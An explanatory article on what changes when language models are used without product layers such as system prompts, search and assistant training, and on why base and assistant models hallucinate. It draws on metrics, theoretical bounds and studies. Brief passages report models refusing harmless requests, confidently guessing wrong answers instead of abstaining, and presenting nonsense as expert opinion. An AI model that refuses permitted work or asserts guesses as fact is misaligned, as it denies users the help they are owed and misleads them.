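# Raw language-model access and hallucination: what is lost when prompts, search and other product layers are removed

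## What is removed when a language model is used raw, and why do people want it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it, one small piece at a time, by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Most people use these models through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which adds several layers to the text predictor. The developer trains it to behave as an assistant, puts instructions before the conversation that the user normally never sees, connects a search engine, checks the output, and provides a screen with links and warnings. Raw access means using a model with one or more of these layers removed. Programmers get it by sending text to a model through an API, the interface a developer offers to other software. Researchers and hobbyists get it by downloading open weights (model parameters that anyone can run) and running them without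 the developer's product.

People who remove layers get more control over the model but may also get more false answers. The increase depends on which layer they remove.

### From base model to chatbot reply

The core is the base model, which is trained only to predict text. If a user types in a question, the model continues the text as a document containing that question might, so it may produce an answer or more questions. According to Arcee AI, most models released as "base" have also been trained on instruction data or gone through early alignment stages. Comparing one of these models with its assistant version will probably understate what assistant training does. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, which has about 398 billion parameters, is an exception. The company saved this copy of its model after training on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) and before adding any instruction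 data.

Assistant training, also called post-training, comes next. A developer typically trains the model to imitate example answers, then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, then rewards it for outputs that pass some test. This training changes the model's weights, so its effects remain when someone downloads them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that OpenAI had trained before release to reason, use a browser and refuse a wide range of harmful requests. Someone who downloads gpt-oss therefore gets a model already trained as an assistant, without the product layers around it.

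Even a trained assistant receives its input as one long string. The chat format is the set of markers that show where the instructions end, where the user's message starts and where the reply belongs. In its guide to "harmony", the chat format for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that the models "will not work correctly" without it. APIs and programs such as Ollama, which runs downloaded models, add the markers automatically, but people who write their own software to run the model must add them themselves. The most basic system message that OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss also includes the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff and the current date. Without those dates, nothing in the input indicates how old the model's knowledge is.

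The system prompt is text that a developer or product places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with one that supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic's updates to this prompt do not apply to the API. Even when a developer leaves the system-prompt field empty, the model may still receive hidden text. In *46 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API in August 2025. GPT-5 answered correctly although he had not supplied the date, both without a system prompt and with one of his own. Another user extracted what looked like a longer hidden prompt that set a default for how wordy answers should be, but Willison could not confirm the wording, and later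 models may differ.

Search and retrieval bring in text from outside the model. Grounding means giving a model documents or search results and having it answer from them. Microsoft's *Web search* uses the term for responses that draw on the public web before the model generates anything. In closed-book answering, the opposite of grounding, the model answers from its parameters alone. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a developer using the company's current API must list search among the tools in the request, and the model may still answer without searching, so enabling search doesn't guarantee a grounded answer.

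Output checks act after the model has written something. OpenAI warns gpt-oss users that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the "system-level protections" of its API and products. It describes these protections in terms of safety and does not indicate that they catch factual errors. OpenAI left the chains of thought of gpt-oss (the working that the model writes before its answer) unrestricted. It warns that they can contain hallucinated content and tells developers to filter or summarise them before showing them to users.

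The outermost layer is what the reader sees. OpenAI's search tool returns the address, title and position of each cited page as data, and the company requires developers who display web results to show the citations as prominent, clickable links. The developer has to build that display, and raw access also comes without the small notice, common in consumer apps, that the assistant can make mistakes. Both cues affect the chance that a reader catches an error, though they don't make the answer more accurate.

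Four common routes to a model keep different sets of these layers:

| Layer | Consumer app | API, no system prompt | Open-weight assistant model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though many "base" releases include some instruction data |
| Chat format | Yes | Yes, the API adds it | Only if the user or the running software adds it | No |
| System prompt | Yes, the developer's own | None from the app; the provider may add a hidden one | Whatever the user writes | None; any text in front is simply text to continue |
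| Search and retrieval | Usually available | Off until the developer enables it | Only if the user connects a tool | No |
| Output checks | Yes | Some, from the provider | Only if the user adds them | Only if the user adds them |
| Citations and warnings | Yes | Only if the developer builds them | Only if the user builds them | No |

Many of the table's entries are conditional because a developer using the API can write a system prompt, enable search and display the links, producing something close to a consumer app. Assistant training is much harder to restore. Arcee AI lists the "substantial compute and expertise" needed to fine-tune its base model among the known limitations.

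### Counting false answers

The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination broadly, including content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. A narrower definition is enough for comparing layers, in which a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. The words "presented as fact" exclude fiction and guesses that the model labels as guesses. Abstention is declining to give a specific answer, for example by replying "I don't know".

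A "hallucination rate" can mean at least four things. For long answers, people count either claims or whole responses:

$$\text{claim rate}=\frac{\text{wrong claims}}{\text{all claims}}\qquad \text{response rate}=\frac{\text{responses with at least one error}}{\text{all responses}}$$

For short factual questions, let $C$ be the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $A$ the number of abstentions. Then

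$$\text{question rate}=\frac{W}{C+W+A}\qquad \text{guessing rate}=\frac{W}{W+A}$$

The guessing rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

Claim rates and response rates can rank the same models differently. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, against 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but that 22.0% of o3's responses had at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Length is one likely reason, since o3 made 7.7 correct claims per response and GPT-4o 6.8, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error. If each of $n$ claims had an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, the response rate would be $1-(1-p)^n$, or roughly 70% for o3, which made about 8.8 claims per response. The actual 22% is far lower, partly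 because it counts only major errors and probably also because errors cluster in the same responses.

The two question-based rates differ even more. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 70 right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 6. Its question rate is 24/100, or 24%. Its guessing rate is 24/(24+6), or 80%. Both figures are correct, and either could appear in a headline as "the hallucination rate".

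Results from real models show why both measures are useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short questions with one correct answer each. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Their accuracy is similar, but their guessing rates, the share of questions they answered wrongly out of those they didn't get right, are 99% and 33%. The models therefore differ almost entirely in what they do when they lack the answer. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

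OpenAI also used the question rate for gpt-oss and reported 78.2% for the larger model and 91.4% for the smaller one on SimpleQA. The models answered without browsing and the test is deliberately hard, so these figures don't measure the share of everyday answers that are false.

### What people gain

The most obvious reason to want raw access is control over instructions and voice. A consumer app's system prompt shapes tone, length and behaviour, and sometimes whole features. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students rather than doing their homework for them, as a set of custom system instructions. Someone writing a novel, or running a customer-service line under a different name, may want none of this. The app's owner can also change the prompt at any time. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok on system-prompt wording that, as Willison noted,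 did not appear in the company's published prompt history. Users of the app had no say in that wording, whereas a developer using an API writes most of the prompt.

The same facts make apps awkward for testing. Anthropic revises its system prompts periodically. For each current model, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with search turned off. Other chats, including those with search on, use unpublished versions. A tester who asks the Claude app the same question in March and in June therefore cannot tell a change in the model from a change in the prompt. An API removes much of this problem, though Willison's experiment suggests that a detail such as a hidden date can still change the input from one day to the next. A tester has the most control with downloaded weights, and can fix the parameters, prompt and sampling settings so that someone else can repeat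 the run.

Developers may also want raw access to save money and time. OpenAI charges for each search action and warns that its most generous setting for long searches can increase both delay and cost. Requests that draw on several sources may take minutes, and the company's sample code for long research allows fifteen minutes. A developer sorting a million product reviews into "pleased" and "displeased" doesn't need search. Open weights can also lower costs, since gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. But removing search may increase hallucination, since OpenAI says in the same model card that browsing tends to reduce it by letting the model look up information it lacks.

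People also want raw access to get fewer unwanted refusals, but this benefit is harder to establish. A cautious system prompt or an output filter can block a harmless request, such as a crime writer's question about poisons, and removing that layer removes the block. But much of the refusing comes from assistant training, which the API and open-weight assistant models keep, and users usually can't tell which layer produced a refusal. Only a base model has had no training to refuse, but it also hasn't been trained to help. Removing product layers such as a system prompt leaves a model's safety training in place, unlike jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, which attack that training directly.

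### More varied output

The best-measured benefit is variety, which is found mostly in base models. A person who asks an assistant for ten story ideas often gets the same idea worded ten ways. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces where this variety is lost. The study used 13 models with 7 billion parameters each from Olmo 3, an open family whose makers released copies from each stage of training. The Think models are trained to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to training on rewards, without the imitation and preference stages. Each model produced 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, which ranged from school mathematics to short stories.

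To measure variety of meaning, the authors turned each output into a vector $e_i$ that represents its content and averaged the distance between all pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr),\qquad K=16$$

A score of 0 means all 16 outputs mean the same thing. The base model averaged 0.32, the final Think model 0.12 and the final Instruct model 0.11. The variety of wording stayed the same or rose, so the assistants were expressing the same content in different words.

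| Olmo 3 model | Variety of meaning kept, relative to base | Mathematics problems right at one attempt (GSM8K) | Stories preferred to the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 56% | – |
| Think | 38% | 93% | over 97% |
| Instruct | 34% | 80% | over 97% |
| RL-Zero (six versions) | 93% | 50–61% | about 50% |

The trade-off is clearest in the stories. In 16 attempts at a prompt, the base model produced about 6.9 distinct stories and the assistants about 2.6, but the language model used as a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, almost always preferred the assistants' stories. It may have favored Instruct because Instruct was trained partly on GPT-4.1's output. But Think was trained to imitate other models and won just as often, so this bias cannot be the whole explanation.

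Some of the variety the assistants lost consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs only, to separate the removal of errors from a real narrowing among good answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than a tenth of the lost variety was real narrowing, and the rest had been wrong code. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained among the correct outputs. The distinction matters to anyone worried about false answers, because varied replies to a factual question with one right answer are mostly wrong.

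Variety can still help accuracy if the user samples several answers. On the mathematics problems, the base model found the right answer at least once in 16 tries about as often as the assistants did, 94–97% of the time. Taking the most common of the 16 answers improved its score by 24%, against 0.4% for Think, whose answers were nearly all alike. This method fails when the most common answer is wrong, and it lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

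The experiment covers only one family of small models, and it ran the base model at a lower temperature (a setting that makes output more predictable) than its makers recommend, which probably shrank the gap. Still, when the Think models had to answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell on the harder tasks and variety did not recover. The paper concludes that the loss of variety is in the weights. If so, removing an app's system prompt or search tool will recover little of it, though the paper also cites work that attributes part of the loss to the chat format.

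Other comparisons also find that base models give more varied answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, with ten samples for each. The base model's samples fell into 9.26 groups on average and the assistant's into 3.58. The samples were grouped by overlap in wording, so two phrasings of one answer can count as two groups, and the base model's figure may overstate the variety of its answers. Agreement between samples is also a rough measure of confidence, which connects this narrowing to the loss of calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right). In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the assistant version on open-ended requests, while the assistant scored 5.95 times higher on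 quality, again as rated by another model.

Researchers who use models as stand-ins for human subjects have another reason to prefer base models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predicted people's behaviour better than their assistant-trained counterparts did in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap widened over successive generations of the Qwen models. The average differences are slight, with effect sizes of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, both below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a "small" effect.

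## Why does a model without assistant training make things up?

The training that makes a base model fluent also leads it to make things up. The model learns to give high probability to text that people might have written, and a confident false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. Some of the resulting errors concern facts the model never saw. In others, the model repeats human mistakes from its training text or imitates an author who would have got the answer wrong.

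### From predicted words to a false answer

Suppose a user gives a base model a line asking for the birthday of a little-known chemist, followed by the word "Answer:". In most training passages of this form a date came next, so the model assigns most of its probability to dates. Nearly all of that probability goes to one date if the chemist's birthday appeared often in training, but it spreads over the whole year if the birthday never appeared. The software then picks a continuation at random, in proportion to these probabilities, and prints something like "12 March", so the reader sees the same kind of answer in both cases.

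The model could also continue with "I don't know", but it gives those words about the same low probability they had in similar training text. People who publish questions with answers usually know the answers, and people who don't know mostly write nothing. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make the same point about a writer who starts a sentence and then admits to having no idea how it ends. Training text rarely contains such admissions, so the model rarely produces them.

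The training objective shows why this happens. For each text $x$ drawn from the training distribution $p$, the model $\hat p$ incurs a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to $x$ shrinks. Training reduces the average penalty:

$$\mathcal L(\hat p)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Suppose a date follows 95% of the birthday questions in the training text and "I don't know" follows the other 5%. A model that always abstained would give dates a probability near zero and be penalized heavily on 95% of the examples. A model gets the lowest penalty by matching the proportions. Such a model gives a date 95% of the time when asked about someone whose birthday it has never seen, and those dates are right about once in 365 tries.

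Nothing in this process marks statements as true or false. OpenAI explains that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. It can still learn spelling, which follows consistent patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no pattern, and OpenAI compares predicting facts like these to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday, which would produce errors however advanced the algorithm.

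A system that produced entire paragraphs at once would make the same errors as one that writes word by word, if both fitted the same text. This is because any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions. Kalai and his co-authors therefore reject word-by-word writing as a statistical explanation for these errors, even though a model that has already produced "she was born on" has to finish with a date. Kalai and Vempala allow that writing word by word may add errors in real models, whose computing power is limited.

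### How often a base model has to guess

Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into a lower limit on the error rate. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from patterns in other data, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can reliably get these facts right only if they were in its training data, so the error rate depends on how many are missing.

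A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the missing share by counting the items that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds and 20 of them are the only example of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. For a model trained on $n$ documents, the resulting bound holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

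The hallucination rate is the share of generated claims that are false. $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. Miscalibration is the gap between the probabilities the model gives to claims and how often those claims occur in real text. The third term is small when false claims vastly outnumber true ones, and the last is small when the training set is large. If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes.

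This version of the bound is useless for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the minimum falls below zero. The two authors fixed this in 2025 with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, in the paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. Their version also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know", which the original left out.

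The new proof links writing valid text to recognising it. Imagine a test in which half the items are real training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test: count a text as accepted if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $\mathcal E$ is the set of plausible errors. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid texts, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), and $\text{err}$ the share of its own output that is false. Then

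$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their actual probability.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$ when generating text, which is more than twice the error's weight of $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ in the test. If the model rejects a valid text, it has given that text too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must lie on other rejected texts, nearly all of which are errors.

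On the birthdays of people absent from the training data, the model can do no better than chance at this test. If those people account for 20% of birthday questions, the model gets at least 10% of the test wrong, and doubling gives an error rate of about 20%. The full result for arbitrary facts, again with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

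where $N$ is the number of training examples, each a question with a response, $s$ is the singleton rate (the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by $N$), and $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. In this setting $\text{err}$ is a question rate.

OpenAI gives the example of a training set in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, and concludes that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact minimum is slightly lower. With 100 million training examples the terms are:

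| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | Singleton rate | 20% |
| $2/K$ | Allowance for valid answers among the low-probability ones (364 wrong dates per person) | 0.5 points |
| $(6\ln N+35)/\sqrt N$ | Allowance for chance in which facts the training set happened to include | 1.5 points |
| $\delta$ | Miscalibration, taken here as zero | 0 points |
| Minimum error rate | | 18% |

With one million examples, the allowance for chance grows to 11.8 percentage points and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops below 8%, so "20% in, 20% out" applies to large training sets. The paper also proves that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so these statistics alone do not force a higher rate.

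The proof uses the facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many facts are missing from it. The calibrated model that reaches the 20% figure memorises every birthday in that data, including those that appear once, and errs only on birthdays that are absent. A real model that fails to memorise some one-off facts will do worse.

### What the bound leaves out

Both versions of the bound assume that the training data contain no errors and that each example is drawn independently from a world that does not change. The original also assumes that each document contains at most one fact and that, after training, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. According to *Innovation* (2026), that last assumption alone gives a bound that becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough. To fix this, Kalai and Vempala also had to assume that unseen claims have equal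 expected frequency in real text.

Most departures from these ideal conditions should raise the error rate. Real text contains mistakes, and users ask questions that are unlike the training data. But predictable facts lower it. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly predict next Tuesday's lunch.

The bound also does not rule out a model that never hallucinates. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors. It escapes the bound through $\delta$. Take a model that always abstains, in a world where only 5% of training answers are abstentions. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% when the true figure is 5%, so $\delta$ is 0.95 and the minimum falls far below zero. Such a model is a very poor predictor of text, and base training would push it away from this behaviour.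 If rescaling the model's high-probability answers would lower the average penalty, training will tend to make that change, and $\delta$ shrinks as a result. That is why OpenAI's paper calls hallucination inevitable only for base models. (The paper separately argues that test scoring keeps models guessing after later training.)

The evidence that real base models are calibrated is narrower than the theory requires. Both papers cite the base version of GPT-4, whose confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions. Calibration is much easier to measure across four answer options than across every claim a model might write, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge the difference.

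The argument also does not explain every invented fact. Book and article titles usually appear many times, in catalogues, on authors' websites and in other people's references, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent them. Yet fabricated references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be responsible, since a model's parameters must store many other kinds of information. The bound does not cover arithmetic either, because the answers follow rules.

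### Learning human mistakes

A model that predicts real text also predicts its errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer that has high likelihood on the training distribution an imitative falsehood. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, answered that you may develop arthritis.

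TruthfulQA includes 437 questions left from an initial set after removing those GPT-3 consistently got right, and 380 more that were written later and not tested on it. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes, and it scores separately whether the answer is informative.

The researchers placed different prompts before the questions to see how much the surrounding text mattered. The default prompt was a short list of ordinary trivia questions with answers. The helpful prompt introduced a Professor Smith, who had been told to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The harmful prompt gave three sample answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist.

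| GPT-3 (175B) prompt | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Default trivia questions | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| No prompt | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of truthful answers, but most of the gain came from declining to answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only three percentage points over the default and remained lower than with no prompt. This is still a large improvement for a reader worried about being misled, since the share of false answers fell from about 80% to 42%.

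The default score is artificially low because that prompt was used to select the difficult questions. The pattern still holds on the 380 untested questions, where the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 with the default prompt, 0.60 with the helpful one and 0.16 with the harmful one.

Larger models were less truthful, with truthfulness falling from 37.0% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20.4% for the largest. Some of this decline arose because small models gave more replies that were true but useless. The share of informative answers rose from 73% to 98% with size. But the larger models had also learned the myths better. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each trick question into an ordinary one, truthfulness rose with size. For example, GPT-3 answered "flying" when asked what broomsticks can be used for, but correctly said that mops clean floors.

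These early results are weak evidence about current models. Several models released soon after the test scored higher, and among their largest versions, truthfulness rose with size on a multiple-choice form of the test. One of them, Gopher, was trained on data filtered more heavily for high-quality sources. Anthropic's model improved with size only after the company had trained an instruction to be helpful and honest into it. Without that step, it showed the same decline as GPT-3. Size alone therefore did not reliably remove imitative falsehoods, though better data or further training helped.

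### A model with no fixed author

The harmful prompt, which imitated a conspiracy theorist, did not change GPT-3's parameters, so it cannot have removed any facts. Yet the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 18.2% with the trivia list to 10.9% with the harmful prompt. So for at least 7% of the questions, GPT-3 could give a true, informative answer but failed to do so after the harmful prompt.

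*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) proposes that a model that predicts the next word can infer properties of the author likely to have written the text so far, and that those properties then shape the continuation. A base model has learned to continue encyclopedias, advertisements, jokes and rants, and has no fixed identity that favours one over another. Whoever writes the prompt therefore also chooses the kind of author the model imitates, often without meaning to. For example, if a medical question is written like a miracle-cure advertisement, the model is likely to continue with more advertising.

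Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) extended this idea in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They proposed that truthful authors share recognisable features, such as a formal style, and that a model groups these authors into a "truthful persona" that it can adopt on any subject. Their main tests used Alpaca, a model already trained to follow instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

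In one test, a simple classifier predicted whether Alpaca would answer TruthfulQA questions truthfully, using the model's internal activity after it had processed each question but before it had written anything. The classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. The wording of the question therefore gave some indication of whether the answer would be true.

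In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the model simply lacks the facts, in which case no choice of author would help. They trained Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after; human judges rated 32% truthful before and 58% after. Training on false answers instead lowered the automatic score to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no improvement, so familiarity with the question format does not explain the gain.

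Learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't teach a model about the climate, so the model probably already had much of the needed information. Part of the gain may also come from learning to say "no", which can produce a good score because many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false premise. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it much more, to 31%.

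Joshi and colleagues also trained a very small model from scratch on arithmetic by invented authors, some of whom consistently misused the operators. A classifier could recover both the correct and the incorrect answer from the model's internal activity, whichever author the model was imitating. At least in this toy setting, the model had computed both answers, and the author it was imitating determined which one it wrote. But each equation was labelled with its author, whereas a real model has to infer the author from the text.

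The objection still holds for the chemist's birthday. Joshi and colleagues limit their account to falsehoods that the training text supports, which excludes invented facts. If no text gave the date, a model imitating a careful scholar can at best produce an admission of ignorance.

More recent work confirms that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacks the relevant fact, though it points to a different mechanism. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that fitted both except for one decisive detail. Separate questions tested whether the model could supply the relevant facts about each scientist. Across 2,925 questions, without search or other tools, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37% of the time.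 The models made many of these errors even when they had answered the separate questions correctly.

Hu and colleagues attribute these failures to strong associations from training that override details in the prompt. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, because short distances and walking often appear together. All the models in these tests had assistant training, so their error rates cannot be taken as rates for base models.

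## Does training a model as an assistant make it more truthful?

Assistant training usually makes a model less likely to repeat popular myths and more likely to decline questions it can't answer. It teaches the model few new facts, if any, and often makes the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers are right.

Knowledge, calibration and abstention are separate outcomes, although people often treat them as one. Training can improve one while making another worse. In the example of the little-known chemist's birthday, a model that has learned the date gives it correctly. A well-calibrated model that lacks the date assigns its guess a probability of about 1 in 365, though it may still print the guess. A model that abstains replies "I don't know", which it could do for every question without having learned any facts.

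The cleanest way to measure the effect is to ask a base model and the assistant trained from it the same questions. Outsiders can rarely do this for frontier models, because developers seldom release the base versions. The figures for GPT-4 are available only because OpenAI published them in 2023. Most of the other evidence comes from open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the strongest current systems.

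### Fewer myths, but few new facts

The best-known evidence of a benefit is several years old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. It then trained a second model on contractors' rankings of outputs, and rewarded GPT-3 for outputs that the second model scored highly.

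The contractors also checked for invented information on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, where the response should use only information in the user's text. They found some in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's, pooled across three model sizes. The prompts came mainly from people who were already using an early InstructGPT, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text also made up less than 9% of the prompts OpenAI collected. The result is evidence that training helps a model stick to its source, but it doesn't show whether training helps with a closed-book question about a chemist.

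Ouyang and colleagues tested closed-book answers with TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, InstructGPT followed that instruction more readily than GPT-3.

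InstructGPT could still produce nonsense, sometimes more convincingly than GPT-3. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that "some experts believe" the sock helps the brain leave its altered state. GPT-3 rambled about the taste of enlightenment and smelly feet. Neither model rejected the premise, but a reader is more likely to believe the answer that cites experts. Ouyang and colleagues, who chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility, and the researchers also found that InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was obvious, as when someone asked what a high-speed cannonball does to a pumpkin.

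*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison of base and assistant versions of many open models. It scored factuality (whether output is true of the world) separately from faithfulness (whether output follows the text and instructions in the prompt). Among 13 models with the standard transformer design, 12 were more faithful in their assistant version than in their base version. Factuality showed no consistent trend, with changes ranging from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 4.2 on a 100-point scale.

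Even the gain in faithfulness should be discounted somewhat, because the category includes tests of following instructions. The largest Gemma 2 model gained 13.0 points for faithfulness overall, but its score rose by 33.6 points for following instructions and 5.0 for reading comprehension, and fell by 0.7 for summarisation. The improvement therefore probably comes more from following instructions better than from making up less. Models that replace some or all of the transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones, which compress earlier text into a running summary, mostly gained nothing in faithfulness.

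Two individual tests are more informative than the averages. Huang and colleagues report that assistant training raised every model's score on TruthfulQA but none of their scores on TriviaQA, a test of ordinary trivia. This suggests that the assistants learned to stop repeating myths they already had the information to reject. If training had added many facts, the trivia scores should have risen too. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that Alpaca became more truthful about unrelated subjects after training on true answers.

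GPT-4 shows the same pattern at a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after training on human feedback. That training barely changed the average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, which was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the assistant. OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions, so the size of the gain on TruthfulQA is less certain than its direction.

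### How a model comes to decline, or fails to

If assistant training adds few facts, it needs another way to reduce false answers. It could train the model to decline when an internal signal, already present in the base model, marks something as unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found evidence of this link in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

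The researchers first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the "unknown" features responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The best features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four kinds.

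These autoencoders came from the base model, which had no training to decline. Ferrando and colleagues next changed the same features inside the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities:

- When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly every question. The same change made it decline to answer about a famous basketball player.
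- When they removed the model's ability to write to that feature, it declined far less often.
- When they strengthened the "known" feature, the number of refusals fell slightly. Asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model had declined before the change and invented an answer after it.

So the base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the chat model uses that distinction when it declines to answer. Google had included examples of declining in Gemma 2's training to encourage this. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that assistant training probably repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. Without that training, the base model doesn't use the distinction to decline, so it gives a date when asked for the chemist's birthday.

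The researchers pushed the features to about twice the usual size of the model's total activity at that point, so the results are stronger evidence of what the features can do than of how much they matter in ordinary use. As a control, they changed random features by the same amount. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported a similar mechanism. The model declines to answer by default because a set of features that amount to "can't answer" is active unless features for known entities suppress it. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, the name activates the known-entity features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

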